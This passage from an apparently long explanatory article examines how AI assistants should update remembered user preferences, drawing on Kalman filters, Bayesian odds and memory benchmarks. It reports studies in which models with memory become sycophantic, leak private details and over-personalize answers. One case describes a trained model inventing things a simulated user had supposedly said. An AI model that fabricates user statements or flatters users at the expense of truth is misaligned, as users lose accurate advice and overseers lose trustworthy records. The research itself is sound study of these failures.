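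Engineers use the Kalman filter to track a moving object from noisy measurements. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) builds on it to model how people and animals learn, and it suits drifting preferences just as well. The filter needs one more number, q, the variance that drift adds between signals. If Ruth's preferred length drifts by about 10 words between signals, q is 100 and q/r is 0.01.

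Let w be the variance of the assistant's error after the last signal. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Drift makes the old estimate less certain, so the error variance rises to u = w + q.
2. The update rate is a = u/(u + r), which is high when the assistant is unsure and low when the signal is noisy.
3. The estimate moves by a times the gap between the new signal and the old estimate.
4. The signal reduces the error variance to w = (1 − a)u.

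After enough signals, the reduction in step 4 exactly cancels the growth in step 1, and the update rate stops changing. At that point u = (1 − a)u + q, so a · u = q. Rearranging step 2 gives u = a · r/(1 − a), and putting that into a · u = q gives

a²/(1 − a) = q/r

The solution is

a = ½ · [√((q/r)² + 4q/r) − q/r]

When q/r is 0.01, a is about 0.095. Each new signal then reduces the weight of old ones by about 9.5%, giving a memory of roughly 10 signals. When q/r is 0.0001, a is about 0.01 and the memory is roughly 100 signals. When q/r is small, a is close to its square root, so halving the noise variance raises the best rate by only about 40%.

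The next table shows the effect of other fixed rates while Ruth's preference keeps drifting by 10 words per signal. The last column covers a sudden change in her preference.

| Update rate | Typical error in the estimate | Signals needed to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71 words | 69 |
| 0.05 | 34 words | 14 |
| 0.095 (best) | 31 words | 7 |
| 0.2 | 36 words | 4 |
| 0.5 | 58 words | 1 |

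Using half or twice the best rate adds only a few words of error, so a rough guess at q and r is enough. But a rate that is off by a factor of ten more than doubles the error.

The filter also adjusts the update rate for new users and after long absences. With the same figures as before, the rate starts at 0.2 for Ruth's first signal, falls to 0.107 by the tenth and levels off at 0.095. If she then stays away for ten weeks, when she would normally have sent 50 signals, drift adds 50q to the assistant's uncertainty, so her first signal on returning should move the estimate 37% of the way toward that signal.

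Designers still have to estimate q and r, which is hard because both make signals more scattered. Piray and Daw point out that the order of the signals helps distinguish them, since drift makes consecutive signals more alike and noise makes them less alike. Signals of 100, 130, 170 and 220 words look like drift, while the same signals in the order 100, 220, 130 and 170 look like noise. A learner that underestimates noise will mistake it for drift and learn too fast, which Piray and Daw suggest may happen in people with anxiety. An assistant could make the same error with a moody user, especially during a horrible week, because several bad days in a row produce similar signals, just as drift does.

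Measuring one person's drift would also take a long time. The difference between two signals n steps apart has a variance of 2r + nq. If q/r is 0.01, the variance is 2.01r for neighbouring signals, 2.1r for signals ten steps apart and 3r for signals a hundred steps apart, so the drift is hard to see until the assistant has well over a hundred signals. A new assistant should therefore start with a drift rate estimated from many users and adjust it slowly.

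*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that keeps two averages, one over a recent window of signals and one in which older signals gradually count for less. The method blends them according to how variable each is, and the paper compares the result to a simplified Kalman filter. But variability is an incomplete guide, because an average of two years' signals can be steady and still out of date.

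### A sudden change

The Kalman filter models preferences as changing in many small steps, but some change suddenly. Ruth has always taken the cheapest train. In June she gets a pay rise, and she may now prefer to pay more to arrive sooner. The assistant can treat whether her preference has changed as a yes-or-no question and update the probability that it has.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% chance that Ruth's preference has changed. If she now prefers speed, she picks the faster train 85% of the time, compared with 15% if she still prefers the cheapest. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance of change divided by the chance of no change. The starting odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Each time she picks the faster train, the assistant multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67.

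| Faster trains in a row | Odds of change | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 3 | 9.58 | 91% |

One contrary choice should make the assistant doubt its estimate, and three should nearly convince it that the estimate is wrong. If the user picks a cheap train in between, the odds that the estimate is wrong are divided by 5.67, which cancels one choice of a faster train. The 15% error rate is realistic, since participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues went against their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time.

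The result doesn't depend much on the starting chance that the user's preference has changed. If that chance were 1% instead of 5%, three choices of the faster train would raise it to 65% and a fourth to 91%, so the lower starting chance requires about one extra signal. But the starting chance should match the period it covers, because a 5% chance of change since last summer implies a much slower rate of change than 5% since yesterday. Misleading runs also become more likely as the record grows. Over a hundred choices, a user whose preference never changes has about a 25% chance of going against it three times in a row at some point.

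A statement such as "I'd rather pay more and get there sooner these days" is stronger evidence of change than a choice, because people who haven't changed almost never say it. Suppose 30% of people who have changed would say so in a given conversation, and that the assistant hears such a statement, or mistakenly thinks it does, from one in a thousand people who haven't. The statement alone then multiplies the odds of change by 300, raising the probability from 5% to 94%. If the user says nothing, the assistant learns very little, since 70% of people who had changed wouldn't have mentioned it either.

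### Three signals from one conversation

Suppose Ruth books three faster trains in one conversation for a conference trip that her employer is paying for. The calculation above would give a 91% chance that she has changed, because it treats each choice as independent evidence and multiplies the odds three times. But all three choices have the same explanation, so together they count as one signal, and the chance that she has changed is 23%.

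In practice, some errors affect a whole conversation and others are independent. Suppose that in 10% of conversations something unusual, such as an employer paying, makes every choice in the conversation misleading, and that independent errors bring the total error rate to 15%. If the user chooses a faster train three times in one conversation, the chance that she has changed rises to 28%, hardly more than after a single such choice. Three such choices on separate trips would raise it to about 91%. A simple safeguard is to count each conversation as one signal, however many times the user repeats herself in it.

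A memory system can also duplicate evidence on its own. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system retrieves an old memory and then saves a new note about the conversation where it used that memory. The new note looks like further evidence but comes from the same source. In one of the paper's shopping examples, a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, but notes derived from an old recommendation of keto bars fill the search results and change the final choice.

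They tested this on 190 questions in four memory systems. Retrieving an old claim six times without saving anything left its share of the search results almost unchanged. Saving a note after each retrieval greatly increased that share in all four systems, and the copies kept crowding out a correction through 30 later searches. To fix this, the researchers admitted only one record from each original source, excluded records that a verified correction had replaced, and checked the final answer against the remaining evidence. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with one language model and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another. These combined figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing copies, and the researchers planted the old claims themselves. But an assistant that rewrites Ruth's profile every week could easily end up with ten notes about bluntness that all come from one evening.

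### One speed or several?

An assistant can comply with Ruth's request for bluntness without changing its lasting estimate of her preference much. Suppose it rates that preference from 0 (gentle) to 1 (blunt) and its lasting estimate is 0.3. On the evening of the bad shift, it should answer at 1, as she asked. With an update rate of 0.095, the lasting estimate rises only to 0.37, so the next morning's answers are slightly blunter than usual. If she made the same request on ten separate evenings, the estimate would reach 0.74.

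*MATE* (2026), a recommender built on a language model, works similarly. It keeps a long-term and a short-term memory of each user, each with its own update rate. Behaviour that repeats an old pattern mostly changes the long-term memory, and behaviour that fits the past few days mostly changes the short-term one.

*Some Memories Must Fade* tests a memory system with and without separate fading rates. The system gives each memory its own lifespan, from 25 days to effectively permanent, and fades it at a matching rate. On 15 synthetic users, accuracy averaged across five types of memory was 60% with separate rates and 48% with a single rate. With the single rate, the system reported expired short-lived facts as unknown only 9% of the time.

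However, the single rate did better on long-lived facts, at 57% against 39%. In that system, memories share storage space inside the language model, so a new short-lived memory can make the model lose an older, lasting one sooner. Storing memories as separate written notes would avoid this. Sorting memories by topic isn't enough. A memory's content could explain at most 36% of the variation in how long it stayed true, because the same fact may be permanent for one user and temporary for another.

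Evidence about values is indirect, and an error can affect many kinds of advice. Both are reasons for a low update rate, but the best rate also depends on how often signals arrive. Suppose Ruth's thrift drifts so slowly that q/r would be 0.0001 if she gave one relevant signal a day. The best rate would then be 0.01, with a memory of about 100 days. If she gives one relevant signal a month instead, 30 times as much drift builds up between signals, and the best rate rises to about 0.05. Each signal then counts for five times as much, but the memory lasts longer, at about 19 months.

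A low learning rate makes the assistant slow to adapt when a user's values change. If Ruth stops objecting to the way farmers treat animals, its advice on food, boots and holidays will all be out of date. A clear statement about a value should therefore override the slow average. Signals from different parts of her life should also count for more than repeated signals of one kind, because they are less likely to share an accidental cause. Three cheap train bookings, for example, might all be for visits to the same friend.

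Nobody in the studies covered so far has measured drift for each of these kinds, so the rates below are starting points for testing.

| Kind | How far one ordinary signal moves the lasting estimate | What should change it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as a home town | Hardly at all if the assistant is guessing | A plain statement |
| Style, such as bluntness | About 10%, while the assistant complies fully in the current conversation | A standing instruction, such as "always be brief" |
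| Tastes, such as food | About 10% | A statement that the taste has changed |
| Values, such as thrift | 1–5%, with most weight on signals from different parts of life | A statement of what matters to her and why |

### PersonaMem-v3's points system

Jiang and colleagues had to set such thresholds when they built test profiles from social-media histories. Their points system counts explicit events double and requires 20 explicit or 50 implicit points for a lasting preference, but only 3 for a short-term intent. The language model that first proposes a preference must also give it a confidence of at least 0.75 for a like or 0.55 for a dislike. Contradictions count against a preference, though the system treats an isolated one as noise. Jiang and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error and describe them as specific to their dataset.

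The numbers would not suit Ruth's assistant. The users in that dataset have more than 4,000 events each over 30 days, or more than 130 a day. At that rate, a user could produce the hundred events that make up fifty implicit points in less than a day, if they all concerned one subject. If Ruth has five conversations a week and gives one relevant signal in each, she would take 20 weeks to give a hundred implicit signals and four weeks to give twenty explicit ones.

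Strict thresholds make more sense for building a test, because a false preference in the answer key would cause good answers to be marked wrong, while leaving out a true one does little damage. An assistant loses more by waiting. With k = 4, Ruth's first signal should get a fifth of the weight, so a rule that ignores her first nineteen signals discards useful evidence.

Parts of the design would still apply. Short-term intents need less evidence because there is less time to gather it. Explicit evidence also counts for more, although a ratio of two to one is probably too low for a full sentence from the user. In the train example, the statement about wanting to arrive sooner was worth about 3.3 choices. Many of the explicit events in the dataset are likes and follows, which are easier to give carelessly than a full sentence.

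### Act, ask or wait

The assistant should keep a single estimate of what Ruth wants, based only on the evidence, and require more certainty before an action where a mistake would be serious. Learning more slowly when the stakes are high would make the estimate less accurate, which would make the assistant's low-stakes decisions worse too.

In the train example, suppose that booking the faster train without asking gains 1 if Ruth wants it and loses 9 if she doesn't, because the ticket is non-refundable. Asking first secures the gain and avoids the loss, but the interruption subtracts 0.25 either way. Listing the faster train beside the cheapest gains 0.5 if she wants it, since she still has to notice and book it, and loses 0.1 if she doesn't. Carrying on as before scores 0.

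| Faster trains so far | Chance she has changed | List both trains | Ask first | Book the faster train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | **+0.04** | −0.02 | −6.70 |
| 2 | 63% | +0.28 | **+0.38** | −2.72 |
| 3 | 91% | +0.44 | **+0.66** | +0.05 |

With no contrary signals and a 5% chance of change, even listing both trains scores slightly below zero, so the assistant should wait. After Ruth chooses one faster train, the assistant should list both, which she can ignore. After two or three, it should ask her. Booking without asking is best only when the chance of change exceeds 97%. The scores use unrounded chances.

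Listing both trains also lets Ruth show that she has changed without having to answer a question.

When one mistake would do much more harm than the other, an assistant may need to be quick to act on a belief and slow to stop acting on it. If serving gluten to someone with an allergy does 99 times as much harm as needlessly avoiding it, the assistant should avoid gluten whenever the chance of an allergy exceeds 1%. It should therefore start after a single mention of an allergy and continue even if the user orders ordinary bread a few times, since the bread may be for someone else. Its estimate of the chance of an allergy can still rise and fall with the evidence in the usual way.

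Plain notes don't include the probabilities this calculation needs, and even *HabitusMem* records its beliefs in words. A designer using such notes has to add the caution another way, for example by requiring the assistant to get the user's confirmation before every purchase above a certain price.

### Provisional memories and expiry dates

A provisional memory records a belief without treating it as settled. *HabitusMem* does this by storing each claim with its evidence, scope and status. Ruth's January request could be stored as "wants blunt answers; one request after a bad shift; that conversation only; active". If she later asked for gentler answers, the status would change to "superseded". If she asked the assistant to stop using the note, the status would change to "retracted", which limits the note's use without implying it was false.

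These labels seem to help a little. In *HabitusMem*'s tests on personal multiple-choice questions, the version with all the fields was more accurate than the version with plain notes, by 1.3 percentage points with one language model and 1.9 with another. On tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, the labelled version had slightly higher average scores, but the plain version was more likely to succeed in all four attempts at the same task. A retrieval rule that withholds provisional notes from unrelated conversations would be more dependable than labels, which can't help if the model ignores them.

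Unlike a trip, most preferences have no end date, so the designer has to guess when they should expire. A bad guess forces the user to repeat herself. If Ruth's vegetarianism expired after six months, the assistant would start suggesting chicken even though she had given no sign that her diet had changed. Allergies should never expire automatically.

An assistant can stop using an expired belief without deleting it. *BehaviorMem* (2026), which builds memories from shopping histories, can make a belief dormant and keep its evidence, which is then available if the user returns to an old interest. Keeping expired beliefs is also safer than letting a model decide what to erase. In *DyadMem*'s tests of 20 language models, the best one scored only 41 out of 100 at deleting the right entries, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken deletions.

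Dormancy suits notes about tastes and style, where the default is usually harmless. The assistant can lower its confidence gradually while it gets no new evidence, as the Kalman filter does during a long absence. A note about style from a single evening might go dormant after a week, while one that Ruth confirmed on ten different days might last a year.

### When to ask a user the assistant already knows

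Asking a user a direct question can give the assistant in a few seconds information that would take weeks to gather from behaviour. After Ruth takes a faster train once, the chance that she has changed is 23%. If the assistant asks whether she has changed, and her answer to such a question is right 95% of the time, a yes multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the chance to 85%. The assistant would need to see about two more of these trips to become as confident by watching. Asking can also uncover her reason, and if she says her employer is paying, the assistant should not change its estimate.

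Inference takes none of the user's time, and it can pick up habits that she wouldn't think to mention. For minor matters such as the length of an answer, the assistant can usually try its best guess and see whether she objects. Questions are most useful when the evidence conflicts, when a mistake would be serious, or when the assistant's own choices have kept it from seeing the evidence. For example, if it never suggests fish, it can't see how she responds to that suggestion.

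Frequent questions are a burden on the user. If an assistant kept 40 preferences for Ruth and confirmed each one every three months, it would ask 160 questions a year, or about three a week. It would be asking in more than half of her conversations. She would probably start agreeing without reading the questions, which would make her answers less reliable.

Some current models already have trouble staying silent when they have no good reason to message the user. When Jiang and colleagues tested this, the four systems based on GPT-5.5 scored between 43% and 48%, while those based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Claude models scored between 79% and 89%. The test covered unprompted messages, not questions in the middle of a conversation, but a designer still can't assume that a model told to ask only when necessary will do so.

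The calculation should include a penalty for interrupting the user, and the penalty should rise with each recent question. If Ruth has already answered several questions that day and the penalty for another is 0.6 instead of 0.25, listing both trains is better than asking, even after she has chosen the faster train three times. A weekly limit on questions would have a similar effect, because the assistant would have to save them for decisions that matter.

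The wording of the assistant's question matters too. If it asks "You prefer blunt answers, don't you?", a tired user may just agree, and the assistant would then record its own guess as her explicit statement. Bose and colleagues saw an extreme version of this with simulated users. When the user elaborated on each answer, a model trained to ask questions learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. People may be harder to lead than simulated users, but a neutral question is still safer, and the assistant should save the question with the answer.

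The best time to ask is usually when the assistant can use the answer straight away. When booking a train for Ruth, for example, it can ask the ordinary question, "Cheapest, or the one that gets in an hour earlier?" She can answer in one word, and the assistant can use her answer for that booking. Before applying it to every later trip, the assistant should wait for a second occasion or ask whether she wants the same next time.

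## What goes wrong when an assistant relies too much on what it remembers?

Waiting for a second occasion helps keep an assistant from learning something false, but it does much less to keep the assistant from using something true where it doesn't belong. If Ruth no longer wanted blunt answers the next morning, the note "Prefers blunt answers" is false, and evidence from other days could show that. But she really is a nurse, so if the assistant answers her question about mortgages by comparing interest rates to drip rates, another hundred conversations about her job won't correct the habit. They may make it worse, because the assistant will have more notes that mention nursing.

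An assistant that relies too much on what it remembers over-personalizes, which means it uses personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive, unwelcome or harmful to accuracy. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when every memory is accurate and relevant to the question. On questions with only such memories, accuracy was 96.0% without the memories and 77.3% with them. About a fifth of the correct answers became wrong, and all of those shifted toward the memory. The percentages could come from as few as 75 questions. The questions came from tests designed to catch this failure, so the drop in everyday use is probably smaller.

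In one of their examples, the user is a cardiologist, which is a good reason to use technical terms when explaining a new guideline. But if the user prefers treatment A and the patient's results favour treatment B, the user's profession isn't evidence for A.

### Personal details in every answer

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions for 20 users, whose histories are adapted from long conversations between pairs of people. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, such as one about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS for someone who talks mostly about cooking. Others sounded related to the user's interests but weren't about the user. About half the test measured repetition by asking varied questions around one interest and checking how similar the answers were. The rest tested sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of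 truth or good advice.

The study tested six language models without memory and with four kinds of memory. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. With the commercial memory system Mem0, GPT-4o-mini's score for leaving personal details out of unrelated answers fell from 99.9 to 48.2 out of 100. A model without memory has no personal details to bring in, so it scores nearly perfectly on that part without showing any judgment. The repetition score is also a rough measure. If Ruth asks for three dinners, all three should be vegetarian, which will make the answers more alike.

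Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention per word as the question. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt as it writes. Systems that simply retrieved old passages did less damage than most systems that condensed a user's history into a profile.

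### Details that cross from one part of life to another

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 4 to 16 memories in the prompt. The median model failed on 53% of 200 scenarios where a memory from one part of the user's life could wrongly affect an answer about another. The median failure rate was about 98% on 200 sycophancy scenarios, where the model could defer to the user's recorded beliefs, and 16.5% on 100 questions that needed a memory for a good answer.

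The two high figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers generated scenarios with a search that favoured those most likely to make models fail, and counted a scenario as failed if any of three answers was bad. A model that fails 53% of scenarios under that rule gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how much its three answers vary. For sycophancy, the range is 72% to 98%, which is still very high. Swapping in memories from other scenarios reduced the leaks by a factor of two to twelve, so the particular memories caused most of them.

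A model can use its memories with restraint and still recall the ones it needs. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked memories in 18% of scenarios and failed to use a needed memory in only 2%. GPT-5.2 leaked least, at 4%, but missed a needed memory 23% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both.

Details about a user can also change how a model interprets other people's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must identify what he is most likely to feel. The answer is joy, regardless of who the user is. The researchers removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user, then added invented user profiles to the prompt. Each profile had an advantaged version, with money and connections, and a disadvantaged one.

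Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with a profile of an advantaged user and 77.4% with a profile of a disadvantaged one, so most of the loss came from having any profile at all. Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Accuracy also differed significantly between the two profiles in seven models, six of which did better when the user was advantaged. A note that Ruth is short of money might therefore make an assistant slightly worse at working out why her sister is upset.

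### Agreeing with a familiar user

Most of these tests use invented people, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from real ones. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them. A language model judged whether each answer acknowledged that the person asking had done anything wrong.

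Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, more than the full conversations did. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised agreement by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed agreement for GPT 5.1, so familiarity doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

Part of the increase in agreement may have nothing to do with the user, since Llama's agreement rose by 15% even when the earlier conversation was synthetic. Political explanations, however, moved toward a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An assistant that learns a user's politics correctly would therefore be more likely to slant its explanations than one that gets them wrong.

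### What a short note leaves out

Suppose Ruth types, "I sometimes wonder if it's kinder not to tell Mia that her boyfriend is lying to her." The assistant gives several reasons to tell Mia, and the conversation ends there. The memory system saves the note, "Believes it is kinder to keep painful truths from friends." The note omits Ruth's doubt, the particular friend and the assistant's arguments, so it reads like one of her values. It could affect the assistant's answer when she later asks whether to tell a colleague about a mistake.

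Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this kind of damage with MIST, a test of 598 questions on science, medicine and moral choices. Each question follows a synthetic conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view and the assistant gently corrects it. The researchers gave five models either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

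Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of moral questions after reading the conversation and on 40.2% after reading Mem0's notes. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.1% and 41.0%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.3%. The moral questions had only two options and came from a collection that excluded controversial cases, so one answer was better regardless of the user's opinion.

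To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the text and the instructions around it separately. These are the rates of switching on moral questions:

| What the model read | Introduced as memories | With minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| The whole conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Replacing the conversation with notes added 10 to 15 percentage points. Presenting the same text as memories added another 4 to 9, so the instructions around the notes matter as well as their contents.

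Summaries about as short as the notes produced much less sycophancy because they included both sides of the conversation and some context, so shortening the conversation is not in itself the problem. Mem0 mainly records what the user says, and its sycophancy rate barely differed between conversations where the assistant had agreed with the user throughout (43.7%) and those where it had argued firmly (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rate was 24.8% when the assistant had agreed and 15.7% when it had argued.

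Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. If Ruth had written "You're right, I should tell her", the note would probably have been accurate. But people often stop typing once they are persuaded, and a system that records only their words will miss the change of mind.

### When notes make a model more discreet

Jiang and colleagues found that giving a model short notes it had written about a user, instead of the user's full history of about 400,000 tokens (word fragments), can reduce over-personalization. They tested whether models could answer general questions without adding personal details, avoid mentioning private events such as a divorce, and follow earlier requests to leave a subject out.

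| Model | Restraint with the full history | Restraint with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 69.9% |

Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers to the questions about sensitive events when it had the full history, but in only 6.5% when it had notes. Omissions from Gemini's notes don't seem to explain the difference, because Gemini showed even more restraint when it used GPT-5.5's notes, while GPT-5.5 showed less when it used Gemini's. Adding 40 of the user's sensitive posts to the notes lowered Gemini's restraint by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues think Gemini treats notes as background but reacts strongly to raw posts, whereas GPT-5.5 treats anything in a tidy profile as safe to mention.

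These results don't contradict OP-Bench, which compared memory with no memory. But they mean that a designer can't assume a memory format will keep working when the model changes, because a format that makes one model more discreet could make its replacement less discreet.

### Do people like being remembered?

People dislike repeating themselves, and someone who has told an assistant about her diet, job and tight budget reasonably expects it to plan a week of meals without asking again. Many of these tests use questions that memory can't improve, so they can't show this benefit. Notes can also correct a model's mistakes. In the MIST conversations where the user had been right, Mem0's notes turned 87% of GPT-5.2's wrong moral answers into right ones.

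In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people assembled memories and past questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. They then compared two answers to each question, one written with their memories and one without, and said which they preferred. The results cover 821 judgments.

| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use memory only when it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
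| Told to use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Told to use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

People tended to prefer answers that used memory when they came from GPT and Claude, but strongly preferred answers without it from Gemini. Some models therefore use memory in ways people like, even though the overall result was nearly a tie. Pushing a model to personalise whenever it could made its answers less popular. The researchers showed each person the 15 pairs, out of 100, in which memory had made the most difference, so the figures don't show how often memory would matter in ordinary use.

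Preferences between answers are also noisy. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference had been strong. Liking an answer doesn't make it good advice, because someone who enjoys hearing that she did nothing wrong may prefer an answer made more sycophantic by what the assistant remembers about her.

Automatic judges are a poor substitute for asking people. On the comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the memory-based answer 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it 81%. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with these judges would end up with more personalisation than its users want.

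### Remedies and their costs

A designer can change what the system stores, filter which memories reach the model, or change how the model uses them. The table shows results for each approach, but the baselines differ, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Remedy | Effect on the fault | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches to the user's moral view: 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall: 73.6% to 72.6% |
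| Let the extractor record the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Same measure: 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall: 73.6% to 75.2% |
| Store a summary of both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | Same measure: 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall: 73.6% to 75.7% |
| Drop memories less than 60% similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leaks: 50% to 0%; sycophancy: 88% to 14% | Failures to use a needed memory: 20% to 97% |
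| Have another model select memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leaks: 50% to 31%; sycophancy almost unchanged | Same measure: 19% to 27% |
| Work out what each memory can support (Ning and colleagues, using Mem0) | Leaks: 31% to 28%; sycophancy: 76.5% to 52% | Same measure: 4% to 1% |

Storing a summary looks best, since it reduced sycophancy a lot and slightly improved recall. But Bensal and colleagues had no method for updating summaries, and they expect contradictions to build up as a history grows. Letting the extractor record the assistant's replies caused a different problem, because their quick version labelled every message as the user's. The notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. A proper version would label each message with its speaker.

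Filtering by similarity has to remove almost all the memories to remove almost all the harm. Selecting memories more carefully helps with irrelevant details but does little about sycophancy, because the memories that cause it are often relevant. A good filter would retrieve the note about painful truths, for example, when Ruth asks whether to tell her colleague. *OP-Bench* shows a similar tradeoff. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The ones that improved *OP-Bench* scores most, by up to 20%, often made the assistant worse at recalling facts, by up to 8.5%.

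MemAdapter, a method that Ning and colleagues propose, leaves the memories in place and limits what they can affect, without any training. The model first lists different tasks in which a memory might come up and what the memory could and couldn't justify in each. It then decides what role the memory should play in the current question, writes an answer, and checks that each part has a proper source. Across five memory systems, the rate of sycophancy failures on PersistBench fell from 76–82% to 51–59%. However, the extra steps make every answer slower and more expensive. With GPT-5.6, the method also made legitimate personalisation from memories worse in three of the five systems.

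Training can teach a similar habit. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 500 pairs of answers, in which the better answer was correct and stated that the user's profile was irrelevant. One model's score on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and its 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage. But both models got worse at following instructions, which is a serious drawback for an assistant.

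*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead uses people's own choices to train a model that predicts when memory improves an answer. The model compares pairs of answers on 12 features, such as length, how relevant the memories are, and whether an answer assumes too much about the user, with weights fitted to 291 clear preferences. For people it had not seen, it predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time, against 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. Going by the study's figures for each assistant, always choosing memory for GPT and Claude and no memory for Gemini would have been correct about 64% of the time, so judging individual answers adds less than the comparison with 55.0% suggests.

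The model's two largest weights were for headings and length, which have little to do with memory, but adding the memory features raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. On the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident, the model was right 88.8% of the time, so an assistant could follow it in those cases and otherwise use memory sparingly. The assistant would have to write both answers before choosing one, and nobody has yet tested whether users are happier with an assistant that works this way.

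It's harder to limit the influence of a user's values than that of their profession, because values should affect some conclusions. If Ruth asks which mattress to buy, her thrift is a reason to recommend a cheaper one, but it isn't evidence that the cheaper one is better for her back. An assistant could avoid this confusion by assessing the mattresses without its notes about her, then using the notes to choose among the ones that would suit her back.

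## Can assistants tell when a preference is out of date?

A memory can be relevant to a question and still mislead the assistant if the user has changed since the system stored it. Suppose Ruth mentions her June pay rise while asking about pension contributions, but never says that she would now pay more for a faster train. The assistant has to infer from the pay rise that what it has learned about her travel preferences may be out of date.

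HorizonBench tests this kind of inference. Li and colleagues used their 13-week study of real people to decide how often its simulated preferences should change, and they published the latest version in November 2026.

### A change that nobody states

Li and colleagues used software to set what each of 360 simulated users would prefer throughout six months, then had language models write conversations to match. Occasionally, a life event, such as a new job, changes two to five related preferences at once. The user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers, though later conversations sometimes show it. Each user's full history averages 163,000 tokens, about as long as a 400-page book. The model being tested then chooses which of five replies suits the user best. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

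One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she says she wants someone to listen, and she likes it when the assistant describes artisans patiently restoring a temple mural. The software records that she prefers storytelling when she needs emotional support. Her restaurant has a fire in October. By November, when she receives a national heritage award, the software has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for "a confidence jolt".

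The reply that fits her old preference tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall. The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate. The other three offer questions to reflect on, quick tips, or sympathy. Any of the five could help a nervous person, so the model has to rely on her history to choose. The step-by-step plan is correct here because the software designates it as correct, but a real woman who liked stories in September might still like them after a fire and an award.

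To check that people would draw the intended conclusions, Li and colleagues showed annotators the old preference and the user's remarks about the event for 60 questions. Individual annotators picked the intended new preference 85% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, since they didn't have to find the event or realise that it mattered.

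### How much of the error comes from change?

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the reply that fit the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had picked evenly among the four wrong replies.

Little of this difficulty comes from preferences changing. The models averaged 27.9% on preferences that had stayed the same and 25.1% on those that had changed. Both scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five models all got wrong without the full history. This filter removed questions where the right reply was also the obvious one. When they required only three of the five models to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.

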